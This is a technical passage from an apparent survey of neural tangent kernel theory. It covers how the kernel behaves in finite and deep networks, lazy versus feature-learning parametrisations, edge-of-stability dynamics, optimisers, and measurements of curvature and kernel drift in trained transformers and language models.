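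Minoza and colleagues did not compare the attribution scores with networks retrained without the examples, so their test measures sensitivity to changed images, not the accuracy of the scores. A network with a constant kernel could also have a high switching rate. On MNIST, adversarial training raised the rate of the plain network, which has no attention, to 43.4%. The attribution methods also generally linearise a network around its trained weights. This requires the network to respond almost linearly to the removal of an example, but its kernel can have changed since initialisation.

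## What happens to the kernel in finite networks and trained transformers

Unlike in the infinite-width limit, a finite network's Gram matrix depends on the random draw of the initial weights and changes during training. A convergence proof can still hold, because it only needs the matrix's smallest eigenvalue to stay above some positive level. In fully connected networks, depth increases the randomness at initialization, while the change during training depends heavily on how the network scales its output.

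### Depth makes the starting kernel random

Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied fully connected ReLU networks with $L$ layers of width $m$. They proved that a diagonal entry of the kernel at random initialisation satisfies

$$\frac{\mathbb E[K(x,x)^2]}{\mathbb E[K(x,x)]^2}\asymp e^{5L/m},$$

where $\asymp$ means equality up to constant factors. The ratio is 1 if every draw of the weights gives the same entry, and the relative standard deviation is the square root of the ratio minus 1.

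The number 5 is the variance of one unit's contribution to a layer. With He initialisation, a layer multiplies the squared length of the activation vector by an average over its $m$ units. Each unit contributes $2z^2$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise, where $z$ is a standard Gaussian number. The contribution has mean 1 and variance 5, so the average has variance $5/m$ and second moment $1+5/m$. Over $L$ layers the second moments multiply to $(1+5/m)^L\approx e^{5L/m}$. Backpropagated signals follow the same rule.

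The unspecified constants matter when $L/m$ is small. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, removed them by computing the exact limit as depth and width grow together with $L/m=r$. For a fixed input dimension, the ratio tends to

$$\frac{e^{5r}}{2r}\Big(1-\frac{1-e^{-4r}}{4r}\Big).$$

| $L/m$ | Example | Ratio | Relative standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
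| 0.001 | 10 layers of 10,000 units | 1.004 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 10 layers of 100, or 100 layers of 1,000 | 1.45 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 50 layers of 100 | 6.9 | 240% |
| 1 | 100 layers of 100 | 56 | 740% |

Making a network ten times wider does not make its kernel more predictable if it also becomes ten times deeper, because the kernel's randomness depends on the ratio $r$ of depth to width. When $r$ is large, rare initializations with huge kernel entries dominate the mean. At $r=1$, each layer's contribution in a typical initialization is about $e^{-2.5}$, or 8%, of its mean. Since $\lambda_{\min}$ cannot exceed the smallest diagonal entry, most such networks train far more slowly than the average kernel suggests.

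Initializing the weights with a variance below the He value removes the randomness. Seleznova and Kutyniok call this regime the ordered phase and prove that the ratio tends to 1 there. But in their simulations, the off-diagonal entries quickly approach the diagonal ones as depth grows, which makes the kernel nearly singular. For two inputs whose off-diagonal entry is a fraction $q$ of a common diagonal entry, $\lambda_{\min}$ is $1-q$ times the diagonal entry.

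*Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen, Misof and Gerken, 2025) finds that the diagonal of the Gram matrix has no finite-width correction for ReLU networks. This agrees with Hanin and Nica's formula for the mean entry, which does not depend on width. For other quantities, the paper's first-order corrections match simulated networks from a width of about 20.

Large transformers are much wider than they are deep, with $L/m\approx0.008$ for GPT-3. The formula would give a relative standard deviation of about 17%, but it doesn't cover residual connections or attention, whose scores add further randomness when there are few heads.

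*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* studies the case in which the width grows much faster than the depth and the kernel is deterministic. As depth grows, the trained network's predictions on new inputs still stop depending on the data. The paper proves that predictions stay useful if the depth grows at a suitable rate with the number of examples and training stops at a suitable time.

### A positive eigenvalue with an unstable Jacobian

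Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, separately tested two conditions from an earlier convergence proof for natural gradient descent, a method that corrects each step for the kernel's uneven eigenvalues. The first, which concerns the start of training, is $\lambda_{\min}(K(0))>0$. The second, which limits movement away from that start, requires the Jacobian $J$ to change by at most $\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}/6$ anywhere within a distance of $3\|e(0)\|/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$ from the initial parameters.

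Their simplest test used the two-layer ReLU network of Du and colleagues and 16 examples in two dimensions. The smallest eigenvalue rose sharply at a width of around 500. The Jacobian condition failed at every width they tried, up to ten million. The best bound they cite for the Jacobian's change shrinks only as $m^{-1/6}$, where $m$ is the width, so halving the bound takes a network 64 times as wide.

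This test is harder than its 16 examples suggest because all the inputs lie on a quarter of the unit circle. At least two of them are therefore within 6 degrees of each other, and the limiting $\lambda_{\min}$ is below 0.02. With a smaller eigenvalue, the condition allows less change and must hold over a greater distance.

With a ten-layer convolutional network and 400 images from CIFAR-10, the Jacobian had full row rank even at small widths, but its change exceeded the proof's limit by many orders of magnitude. Adding data made this worse. Wenger and colleagues measured the change at random points on the edge of the allowed region, but gradient descent may travel a shorter distance, through areas where the Jacobian changes less. Their result shows that the proof does not apply to these networks, which may still train well.

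As two-layer networks became wider, the measured relative distance between initial and final weights approached zero. In the convolutional networks, it stayed large even at widths beyond those used in practice, provided the networks were trained to high accuracy.

### How fast the kernel moves

The error equation $de/dt=-Ke$ needs a companion equation for $K$. Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, derive an infinite chain of them. Apart from a factor of $1/n$ for averaging the loss over examples,

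$$\frac{d}{dt}K(x,x')=-\sum_{i}K^{(3)}(x,x',x_i)\,e_i ,$$

where $K^{(3)}$ measures how the kernel responds to a parameter step that raises the output on $x_i$. A similar equation gives the change in $K^{(3)}$ in terms of a fourth-order kernel $K^{(4)}$, and so on.

A small model makes the chain explicit. Consider a linear network with one hidden layer, trained on a single example with input 1 and target $y$:

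$$f=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m a_ib_i,\qquad K=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m(a_i^2+b_i^2).$$

Differentiating along the gradient of $f$ gives $K^{(3)}=4f/m$ and $K^{(4)}=4K/m$. The chain closes, and $K^2-4f^2/m$ stays constant during training. If the output starts at 0 and the kernel at 2, then once the loss reaches zero

$$K=2\sqrt{1+\frac{y^2}{m}} .$$

With 100 units, the kernel grows by 0.5% when the target is 1 and by 41% when the target is 10. The error still decays exponentially in both cases because the kernel never falls below its starting value. Kernel movement alone therefore doesn't break a convergence argument, since the direction of the movement also matters.

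Huang and Yau prove the same scaling for deep networks with smooth activation functions. Under the conditions below, $K$ changes at a rate of at most order $(1+t)/m$, up to logarithms. Lee and colleagues had proved only that $K$ changes by at most order $1/\sqrt m$, although their experiments suggested $1/m$. The bound improves because flipping the signs of all the output weights reverses the sign of $K^{(3)}$ but leaves $K$ and $K^{(4)}$ unchanged, so $K^{(3)}$ averages to zero at initialization.

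With this bound, the loss decays exponentially if the width is of order $(n/\lambda)^3$ up to logarithms, where $\lambda$ is a lower bound on $\lambda_{\min}(K(0))$. For $n=100$ and $\lambda=0.1$ this is $10^9$, compared with $10^{12}$ for the fourth-power requirement that Huang and Yau improve on. The required width grows with the logarithm of the desired accuracy, so the theorem guarantees any chosen loss above zero, but not a loss of exactly zero at a fixed width. It assumes that any small group of training inputs is linearly independent by a fixed margin, which rules out near-duplicates.

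Cutting the chain off at order $p$ gives a finite system of equations. For a limited training time, its predictions approach the network's as $p$ grows. Unlike the infinite-width kernel, the truncated system's kernel can change with the data. Huang and Yau suggest that such changes explain why, in an earlier comparison, convolutional networks beat the kernel methods derived from them by 5 to 6 percentage points.

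Hanin and Nica's second theorem describes the first training step in deep ReLU networks. For a batch of one example, the mean relative change in that example's diagonal entry, per unit of learning rate, is of order

$$\frac{L^2}{m\,d}\,e^{5L/m},$$

where $d$ is the input dimension. A network of 100 layers and 1,000 units has the same $L/m$ as one of 10 layers and 100 units, so their starting kernels are equally random. The deeper network's kernel nevertheless moves ten times as far in the first step.

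### Output scale, with or without width

In the small model, multiplying the output by a factor $\alpha$ has the same effect as widening the network. The inner function $f$ then only has to reach $y/\alpha$, and the kernel grows by the factor $\sqrt{1+y^2/(\alpha^2m)}$. Multiplying the output of a 100-unit network by 10 keeps the kernel as steady as using 10,000 units.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that this holds for nearly any differentiable model. They compare how much one gradient step changes the loss with how much it changes the Jacobian. For squared loss, training is lazy if

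$$\|e(0)\|\;\frac{\|D^2u\|}{\|J\|^2}\ll1,$$

where $D^2u$ is the second derivative of the outputs with respect to the parameters. Multiplying the model by $\alpha$ multiplies $\|D^2u\|$ by $\alpha$ and $\|J\|^2$ by $\alpha^2$, so the left side falls as $1/\alpha$ if the initial output is zero. In the small model it equals $y/(2\alpha\sqrt m)$.

The effect of width depends on the prefactor. A two-layer network with prefactor $1/\sqrt m$ becomes lazy as $m$ grows, because the sum of $m$ terms can reach $\sqrt m$ times the required size. With prefactor $1/m$, the largest possible output does not grow with $m$, and the kernel moves by a similar amount at any width. In the small model, the $1/m$ prefactor corresponds to $\alpha=1/\sqrt m$, and a target of 1 raises the kernel by 41% whether there are 100 units or a billion. A width threshold such as the one Minoza and colleagues estimate therefore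 means little unless the output scale is also fixed.

Chizat and colleagues also prove exponential convergence with no condition on width. The Jacobian $J$ must have full row rank at the start, the initial output must be small, and $\alpha$ must exceed a threshold. For squared loss and an initial output of zero, the threshold is $32\,\|J\|\,\ell\,\|y\|/\sigma_{\min}^3$, where $\ell$ bounds how fast the Jacobian changes with the parameters and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of $J$. In the small model with $m=100$ and $y=10$, the threshold is 16, although the model converges at any scale. The theorem explains why enlarged output weights helped in the proofs of Bombari and colleagues and of Song and colleagues. It would also apply to a smooth transformer with a large enough output scale, on a data set small enough for $J$ to have full row rank.

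Language-model pretraining has many more outputs than parameters, so $J$ cannot have full row rank. For such cases, Chizat and colleagues prove that lazy training still converges exponentially, but to a local minimum that is generally not global. The proof requires a strongly convex loss, an initial output of zero and a Jacobian whose rank is constant near the initial parameters.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 show the cost of laziness. They trained convolutional networks normally and with $\alpha=10^7$, which makes the network behave like its linear approximation:

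| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide ResNet, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The linearised networks failed to fit even the training images, although they had more than enough parameters to do so. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's poor conditioning, which means that training makes almost no progress along the slow directions in any practical amount of time. In earlier work, a different linearised network designed to avoid the conditioning problem had reached 77.4% test accuracy.

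### Standard, NTK and maximal-update parametrisations

A parametrisation fixes how the initial weights, the prefactors and the learning rate scale with width. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Greg Yang and Hu (2020) classify parametrisations of fully connected networks. They compare the NTK parametrisation with the standard one, the default in PyTorch, and propose a "maximal update" parametrisation.

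For a network with one hidden layer, the differences follow from counting powers of $m$. The table assumes a scalar input of size 1, hidden weights that start at size 1, and one gradient step with an error of size 1. It gives typical sizes, without constants, after including any prefactors in the weights.

| | Standard, learning rate $1/m$ | NTK | Maximal update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output weight at the start | $1/\sqrt m$ | $1/\sqrt m$ | $1/m$ |
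| Network output at the start | 1 | 1 | $1/\sqrt m$ |
| Change in a hidden unit | $m^{-3/2}$ | $m^{-1/2}$ | 1 |
| The same at $m=10{,}000$ | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Change in output from the output weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Change in output from the hidden weights | $1/m$ | 1 | 1 |

The standard parametrisation needs a learning rate of $1/m$ because the updates to all $m$ output weights change the output in the same direction. At width 10,000, a step of size 1 would change the output by about 10,000 times the error. At a learning rate of $1/m$, nearly all the learning in this shallow network happens in the output weights. In deeper networks with the standard parametrisation, the last hidden layer changes by $m^{-1/2}$, as it does under the NTK parametrisation.

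The NTK parametrisation reproduces the kernel regime, in which each hidden unit hardly moves. The maximal-update parametrisation starts with much smaller output weights and compensates with a larger effective step for the hidden weights. For one hidden layer, it is equivalent to the mean-field scaling, which uses a $1/m$ prefactor.

Yang and Hu prove that if training neither blows up nor leaves the function unchanged, the infinite-width limit either learns features or follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. The theorem assumes a tanh or smoothed ReLU activation and a training time that does not grow with width. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to adaptive optimisers, for which a nonlinear analogue replaces the kernel regime.

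Making a network wider does not always make the eigenvalue argument apply. Under the maximal-update parametrisation, one step of ordinary size changes the kernel by a fixed fraction at any width, so $\lambda_{\min}(K(0))$ is a poor guide to $\lambda_{\min}$ later in training. Standard networks of practical width also learn features, because people do not usually shrink the learning rate as $1/m$ when they train them.

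*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* disputes the claim that lazy networks learn little. It reports that increasing the width of a ReLU network trained on text from 10,000 to 30,000 raised the total distance moved by the last hidden layer from 4.9 to 10.6. The largest movement of any single unit also rose, from 0.096 to 0.138, whereas in the kernel regime it should fall by a factor of about 1.7. These runs had not reached the infinite-width scaling, so they can't show what happens in the limit.

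The paper also proves that the inner product of two inputs' hidden vectors keeps changing at infinite width. A scaling estimate reconciles this with Yang and Hu's theorem. The inner product is a sum over $m$ units, so it starts at order $m$, and in the kernel regime it changes by order 1. Yang and Hu divide the inner product by $m$, as the next layer's prefactors do, so the change becomes order $1/m$ and vanishes at infinite width.

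### A target that a fixed kernel learns slowly

Let each input consist of $d$ coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and let the target be one unknown coordinate, $y=x_j$. A fixed-kernel method whose output starts at zero predicts with a weighted sum of the $n$ functions $K(\cdot,x_1),\dots,K(\cdot,x_n)$. These functions do not depend on $j$. The $d$ coordinate functions are orthonormal, so an $n$-dimensional space captures on average at most a share $n/d$ of their squared length. The expected squared error, averaged over $j$, is therefore at least

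$$1-\frac nd ,$$

where always answering zero gives an error of 1. With 10,000 coordinates and 5,000 examples, the error on new inputs is at least one half.

This bound holds even when training converges exponentially, and it applies to every kernel chosen before seeing the labels, including the limiting kernel of a transformer and the empirical kernel of a finite network at random initialization. In this example, the Gram matrix of the inputs has a smallest eigenvalue of about 860 by a standard random-matrix estimate, so a linear model fits all 5,000 labels exponentially fast and still predicts poorly.

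A network whose kernel can move needs far fewer examples. Take

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^d(u_i^2-v_i^2)\,x_i,\qquad K(x,x')=4\sum_{i=1}^d(u_i^2+v_i^2)\,x_ix_i' .$$

As training raises $u_j$, the kernel puts more weight on coordinate $j$. According to Yang and Hu, *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* shows that training networks of this type from a large initialisation leads to the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, as a fixed kernel does. A very small initialisation leads instead to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. Compressed-sensing theory shows that minimising that sum finds a single relevant coordinate from a number of examples proportional to $\log d$, a few dozen here.

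If the target is the product of two unknown coordinates and $d=10{,}000$, there are about 50 million candidate functions, so by the same argument a fixed kernel needs about 25 million examples to bring the average error down to one half. For a related problem, in which the target depends on a few directions of the input, Yang and Hu cite a proof that the mean-field limit of a two-layer network generalises at a rate independent of $d$, while the NTK limit does not.

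### Kernels measured during training

Measurements during ordinary training show the kernel adapting to the task. Seleznova and Kutyniok trained fully connected ReLU networks with 20 layers of 300 units on MNIST, using Adam at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, and computed the kernel on 100 images. At the start, its entries did not depend on the labels. During training, entries for pairs of images of the same digit grew relative to the others, forming a visible block for each class. Most of the change came early. The kernel changed even in the ordered phase, where, by their theorem, the first step leaves the kernel of a very deep and wide network unchanged.

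*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) reports a similar time course for a vision transformer trained for 800 epochs as a masked autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct hidden parts of its input. The kernel's distance from a reference kernel, measured on 10 fixed training points, fell sharply during the first 50 epochs and stayed near zero afterwards. The $10\times10$ kernel matrix looked the same from epoch 219 to epoch 799. Wu and colleagues also saw early drift and later stability in their small synthetic test.

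The paper presents this as support for kernel theory, but the kernel became stable only after moving away from $K(0)$. Convergence proofs based on $K(0)$ need the kernel to change little early in training, which is when this one changed most. The later stability is unsurprising under Huang and Yau's equation, because the kernel changes at a rate proportional to the prediction errors and so slows down as they shrink, even in a network that has learned features. Measuring the kernel on ten points also gives little information about the smallest eigenvalue on a full training set, which is never larger than the smallest eigenvalue on any subset.

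A weaker theorem could still hold if the kernel settles late in training. If $K$ stays nearly constant after some time $t_0$ and $\lambda_{\min}(K(t_0))$ is positive, the error decays exponentially from then on. The proof would have to start from a trained network, so it would not explain the early phase of training.

*Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) tracks how well the kernel aligns with the targets in a linear network and a simple vision transformer, each trained at several learning rates. Higher alignment means that more of the target lies along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, where the error shrinks quickly. Alignment usually jumped or rose quickly while the loss curvature was falling, and rose more slowly or even fell while the curvature was rising. These curvature swings occur when the steps are large, so a theory that assumes infinitesimal steps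 leaves out part of the mechanism.

*Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan, 2024) studies infinite limits in which the attention layers keep changing during training. The query length, the number of heads or the depth can go to infinity, and each choice gives a different limit. Because the kernel is not frozen in these limits, they do not provide the fixed $\lambda_{\min}$ on which the convergence proofs depend.

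*Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) accepts that real transformers are not purely lazy and assumes that the kernel drifts in a controlled way. In its theorem the error on new data falls as a power of the number of examples, with exponent

$$\frac{2s}{2s+1/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ describes how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues decay and $s$ how well the target fits the kernel. If $\beta$ does not change during training, the exponent is the same as for a fixed kernel. With $s=\tfrac12$, a drift in $\beta$ from 1.5 to 2 would leave the exponent somewhere between 0.60 and 0.67. The theorem bounds the total drift by assumption, so whether it covers a given transformer remains an empirical question.

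Yang extends a proof for multi-layer causal transformers to networks that also train the output matrices of their feed-forward layers. The extension keeps those matrices within a distance of their initial values that shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$. Yang leaves feature learning to future work.

### Fine-tuning, the best case for a fixed kernel

Yang and Hu prove that an infinitely wide network trained entirely in the kernel regime gains nothing from pretraining over random initialisation on a new task, even if fine-tuning updates all the weights and not just a new output layer. In their experiments, the infinite-width NTK produced essentially random word embeddings, while the feature-learning limit separated the names of American cities from those of states. Language models do benefit from pretraining, so their pretraining cannot take place entirely in the kernel regime.

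A fixed kernel can describe fine-tuning after pretraining. The kernel at the pretrained weights already contains the learned features, and it may change little during a short period of further training. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi et al., 2023) investigated this possibility. *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* (2026) draws on that work when it discusses using pretrained weights, instead of random ones, as the reference point for a fixed kernel.

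Several obstacles to the eigenvalue argument are smaller in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a two-output classifier on 1,000 examples gives 2,000 outputs, far fewer than GPT-2 small's 124 million parameters, so the Jacobian can easily have full row rank. The criterion of Chizat and colleagues is also easier to meet because it is proportional to the initial error, which is smaller if the pretrained model already does fairly well and the data set is small. Near-duplicate inputs with different labels remain a problem unless the pretrained model can already distinguish them.

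*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that in networks containing pretrained transformer decoders, the kernel stays stable during fine-tuning if the width and hidden dimension are large enough. The usual results assume independent random weights, which a pretrained model does not have. Whether a particular model is wide enough still has to be checked by measuring its kernel before and after fine-tuning.

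The case weakens as the fine-tuning set grows. Even the smallest training set in Yang's GPT-2 experiments has far more outputs than the largest model has parameters, so the kernel's Gram matrix on that set is singular at any weights, including pretrained ones.

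## Practical learning rates, optimisers and cross-entropy loss

Most of the convergence proofs analyse plain gradient descent with tiny steps on squared loss. Even fine-tuning, where a fixed kernel is most plausible, uses finite steps, an optimiser such as Adam and usually cross-entropy loss.

### How large a step a fixed kernel allows

With a fixed Gram matrix, each step multiplies an error component by $1-\eta\lambda$, so the step size must stay below $2/\lambda_{\max}$. In the linear model with eigenvalues 2 and 0.1, the limit is 1. A step size of 0.9 multiplies the error that the two examples share by $-0.8$ and the difference between their errors by 0.91. Both shrink, although the shared error changes sign at every step, and the difference falls a hundredfold in 49 steps. With a step size of 1.1, the shared error grows to 38 times its original size in 20 steps.

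The convergence proofs use learning rates far below this limit. For these two eigenvalues and two examples, the formula of Du and colleagues, $\lambda_0/(4n^2)$, gives a learning rate of 0.00625, at which the difference needs about 7,400 steps. The gap between the formula's rate and the limit grows with the size of the data set, and was a factor of 16,000 in the earlier case of 100 examples. The proofs need such small rates because they require the loss to fall at every step, which it doesn't do in ordinary training.

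### Steps above the limit

A real network can recover from a step size that is too large for a fixed kernel. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2020 finding by Lewkowycz and co-authors, who called this the catapult. The loss rises at first, the parameters leave the region where they started, and training settles in a flatter region where the step size is stable.

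The small linear network of the previous section, with $m$ hidden units and one example, shows how this happens. Let the target be 0, so that the output $f$ is also the error. Writing out one gradient step gives

$$f\ \to\ f\Big(1-\eta K+\frac{\eta^2f^2}{m}\Big),\qquad K\ \to\ K-\frac{\eta f^2}{m}\,(4-\eta K).$$

If $\eta$ lies between $2/K$ and $4/K$, the output grows while the kernel $K$ shrinks. For example, with $m=100$, $\eta=1.1$, a starting output of 1 and a starting kernel of 2, the loss climbs from 0.5 to 1.43 in five steps. By then the kernel has fallen to 1.80, just below the threshold of $2/1.1\approx1.82$, so the loss starts to fall. The kernel ends near 1.55. If $\eta$ is above $4/K$, the kernel grows too, and training normally diverges.

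The recovery depends on finite width. With 10,000 units and the same starting values, the loss has to reach about 94 before the kernel has dropped enough for training to recover. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel never drops and the loss grows without bound.

### The edge of stability

In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and four co-authors reported that networks approach the step-size limit by themselves even when training starts well below it. They tracked the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. For squared loss the Hessian is

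$$H=J^\top J+\sum_i e_i\,\nabla^2u_i ,$$

where $\nabla^2u_i$ holds the second derivatives of output $i$. The matrix $J^\top J$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the Gram matrix $K=JJ^\top$. When the errors are small, the sharpness is therefore close to $\lambda_{\max}(K)$, and the limit $2/\lambda_{\max}$ is the same limit in both descriptions.

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the pattern with a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 with squared loss, using the full data set at every step. The step size was 0.01, which sets the limit on the sharpness at $2/0.01=200$. The sharpness rose steadily and reached 200 around step 2,900. The weights then swung back and forth along the top eigenvector of the Hessian, with growing swings that eventually raised the loss. The sharpness then dropped quickly below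 200, and the swings died down. This cycle, known as training at the edge of stability, repeated for the rest of training, while the loss kept falling over longer periods. With one unstable direction, the cycles resemble a series of catapults.

The drop in sharpness comes from a term that a quadratic approximation of the loss leaves out. Let $\bar w$ be the centre of the oscillation, $u$ the top eigenvector, $x$ the current displacement along it and $S$ the sharpness. Then

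$$\nabla L(\bar w+xu)\approx\nabla L(\bar w)+xS\,u+\tfrac12x^2\,\nabla S(\bar w).$$

The middle term drives the oscillation and averages out because $x$ is positive as often as negative, but the last term remains because $x^2$ is never negative. Each gradient step therefore includes a small step in the direction that lowers the sharpness, and wider oscillations make that step larger.

Cohen and colleagues average over the oscillation to get a smooth path, which they call a central flow:

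$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\Big[\nabla L+\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S\Big],\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{2\,\langle\nabla S,-\nabla L\rangle}{\|\nabla S\|^2}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the average of $x^2$, and its value is the only one that holds the sharpness at exactly $2/\eta$. The flow follows the loss gradient with its component along $\nabla S$ removed. In the vision transformer, a second direction became unstable around step 3,600, and a more general version of the flow handles any number of unstable directions. The weights of gradient descent stayed close to those of the central flow but moved far from those of ordinary gradient flow after step 2,900.

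This is a problem for convergence proofs that start from gradient flow, since gradient descent follows a different path once it reaches the edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues add that the known bounds on the distance between the two paths grow exponentially with training time, although the paths stay close in practice before the edge. The central flow doesn't provide a substitute theorem, because its derivation is informal, it covers only full-batch training, and nobody has explained why the sharpness tends to rise.

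The feedback also requires the kernel to change. If the outputs are linear in the parameters, $J$ and the Hessian are constant and $\nabla S=0$, so the swings do not affect the sharpness and grow until training diverges. Near the end of training on squared loss, a fall in sharpness is almost exactly a fall in $\lambda_{\max}(K)$. A network that trains at the edge of stability is therefore outside the kernel regime, at least along its steepest directions.

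This mechanism does not control $\lambda_{\min}$. At the edge of stability, $\eta\lambda_{\max}$ is about 2, so each step shrinks the slowest part of the error by a fraction of $2/\kappa$, where $\kappa=\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$. Reducing that part a hundredfold takes about $2.3\kappa$ steps if $\lambda_{\min}$ stays constant, which a proof would have to show.

### Minibatches, momentum and Adam

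Stochastic gradient descent computes each gradient on a random batch of examples. If the kernel is fixed, the average error still follows the rule above. But errors of opposite sign cancel in the average, so it can shrink while the typical error grows, which makes the squared error a better test of convergence.

A linear model that can fit all its $n$ examples gives an exact limit. Suppose the inputs have length 1, each batch contains one example, and the optimiser multiplies its gradient by $n$ so that the average step is right. A step on example $i$ changes the squared distance to a solution by

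$$-2\eta n\,e_i^2+\eta^2n^2e_i^2 ,$$

which is negative only if $\eta<2/n$. The full-batch limit is $2/\lambda_{\max}$, and $\lambda_{\max}$ lies between 1 for orthogonal inputs and $n$ for identical ones. So noise lowers the limit by a factor of $n$ when the examples are orthogonal and hardly at all when they are nearly the same. In the two-example model, whose inputs are similar, the limit drops from 1 to 0.95. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, derive the general condition, in which the variation of the Hessian between batches adds a term to the growth of the squared error. If no parameters fit every example, the noise also persists at the best fit, and the error settles at a level that depends on the step size.

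Momentum replaces the gradient with a running average of recent gradients. With a fixed kernel and an averaging factor $\beta$, the error equation gains a memory of the previous step:

$$e_{t+1}=e_t+\beta\,(e_t-e_{t-1})-(1-\beta)\,\eta K e_t .$$

Momentum raises the stability limit from $\eta\lambda_{\max}<2$ to $\eta\lambda_{\max}<2(1+\beta)/(1-\beta)$, where the right-hand side is 38 for the common choice $\beta=0.9$. At equal step size, the slow directions shrink at the same rate with or without momentum, so the benefit comes from allowing larger steps. Kalra and colleagues include weight decay of strength $\gamma$, which changes the sharpness limit to $(2/\eta-\gamma)(1+\beta)/(1-\beta)$.

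Adam also divides each parameter's update by the recent size of that parameter's gradient. Let the diagonal matrix $P$ hold those sizes. The error equation then contains

$$K_P=JP^{-1}J^\top$$

in place of $K$. If all the entries of $P$ are positive, $K_P$ is invertible exactly when $K$ is, so the requirement of at least as many parameters as outputs stays. But $P$ depends on the gradients, which shrink with the error, so $K_P$ changes even if $J$ is constant. In the extreme case of a model with one parameter equal to its output, and no averaging over past steps, each update has size exactly $\eta$. With $\eta=0.01$, an error of 1 falls in a straight line to zero in 100 steps. If it starts at 1.005 instead, it ends up jumping between 0.005 and $-0.005$. There is no exponential decay, and the error cannot settle without a smaller step size.

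This is consistent with the nonlinear analogue of the kernel regime in *Tensor Programs IVb*. A convergence proof could still bound $\lambda_{\min}(K_P)$ from below, but it would have to control the gradient history as well as the movement of the weights.

### Measurements in language models

Computing the sharpness of a large model takes a lot of computation, so Kalra and colleagues instead use a quantity they call critical sharpness. They search for the smallest step size along the direction of the next update that raises the loss, then divide 2 by it. This takes five or six evaluations of the loss. Critical sharpness measures curvature along the update, so it can be smaller than the sharpness.

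They trained GPT-style models at three learning rates with AdamW (Adam with weight decay) and measured the sharpness after rescaling the parameters by $P$. The sharpness fell while the learning rate warmed up, stayed at the predicted limit while the learning rate was constant, and rose when the learning rate decayed. In OLMo-2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model trained on 4 trillion tokens, the critical sharpness dropped early and then rose through the rest of pretraining. The learning rate was falling for most of that run, so the limit was rising. The curve is therefore what one would expect near the limit, but it does not show how close the run was.

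Cai and colleagues tested this more directly at over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs, using models of 43 million to 787 million parameters trained with AdamW. They froze the quadratic approximation of the loss at each checkpoint and simulated training on it at various learning rates. In one example, the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times. At most checkpoints, the stability threshold was near the real learning rate. The exceptions were runs with small batches and periods after a large enough cut in the learning rate. With a peak learning rate of 0.04, the highest stable learning rate was about a tenth of the actual one, and the final loss was worse.

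They first had to correct for negative curvature, which they found throughout training. The quadratic approximation diverges along directions of negative curvature at any step size, although the real network trains normally. After warm-up, the most negative eigenvalue was at most a tenth as large in magnitude as the most positive one. Neither $J^\top J$ nor its counterpart for cross-entropy can have a negative eigenvalue, so the negative curvature must come from the second derivatives of the outputs. In the kernel argument, these derivatives contribute only a small correction that disappears at large width.

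Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, measured how long a fixed kernel stays accurate in a 150-million-parameter transformer trained with Adam and cross-entropy on 3 billion tokens. At every tenth of the run, they replaced the network with its linear approximation, kept the optimiser's state and trained for another tenth. The table gives the share of the total run for which the linear model predicted the fall in loss to within 10%. The largest possible entry is 10%, because each linear continuation covers a tenth of the run.

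| Sequences per batch | From 10% of training | From 30% | From 50% | From 70% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 10.0% |
| 64 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 10.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 7.7% | 10.0% |

A fixed kernel stops matching training almost at once in the early stages but matches it well near the end. The decaying learning rate probably accounts for part of the improvement, since smaller steps move the weights less. Even if the kernel matched late training perfectly, the loss would not converge exponentially to zero, because the Gram matrix is singular on this much text.

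The curvature spectrum supports a similar conclusion. Meterez and colleagues resolved eigenvalues across six orders of magnitude and found a group of large ones followed by a long power-law tail. In a direction with a millionth of the largest curvature, plain gradient descent at the edge of stability would need about 2.3 million steps to reduce the error a hundredfold. The whole run has only about 2,900 steps at 1,024 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch, so nearly all the progress must come from a small part of the spectrum, at the opposite end from $\lambda_{\min}$.

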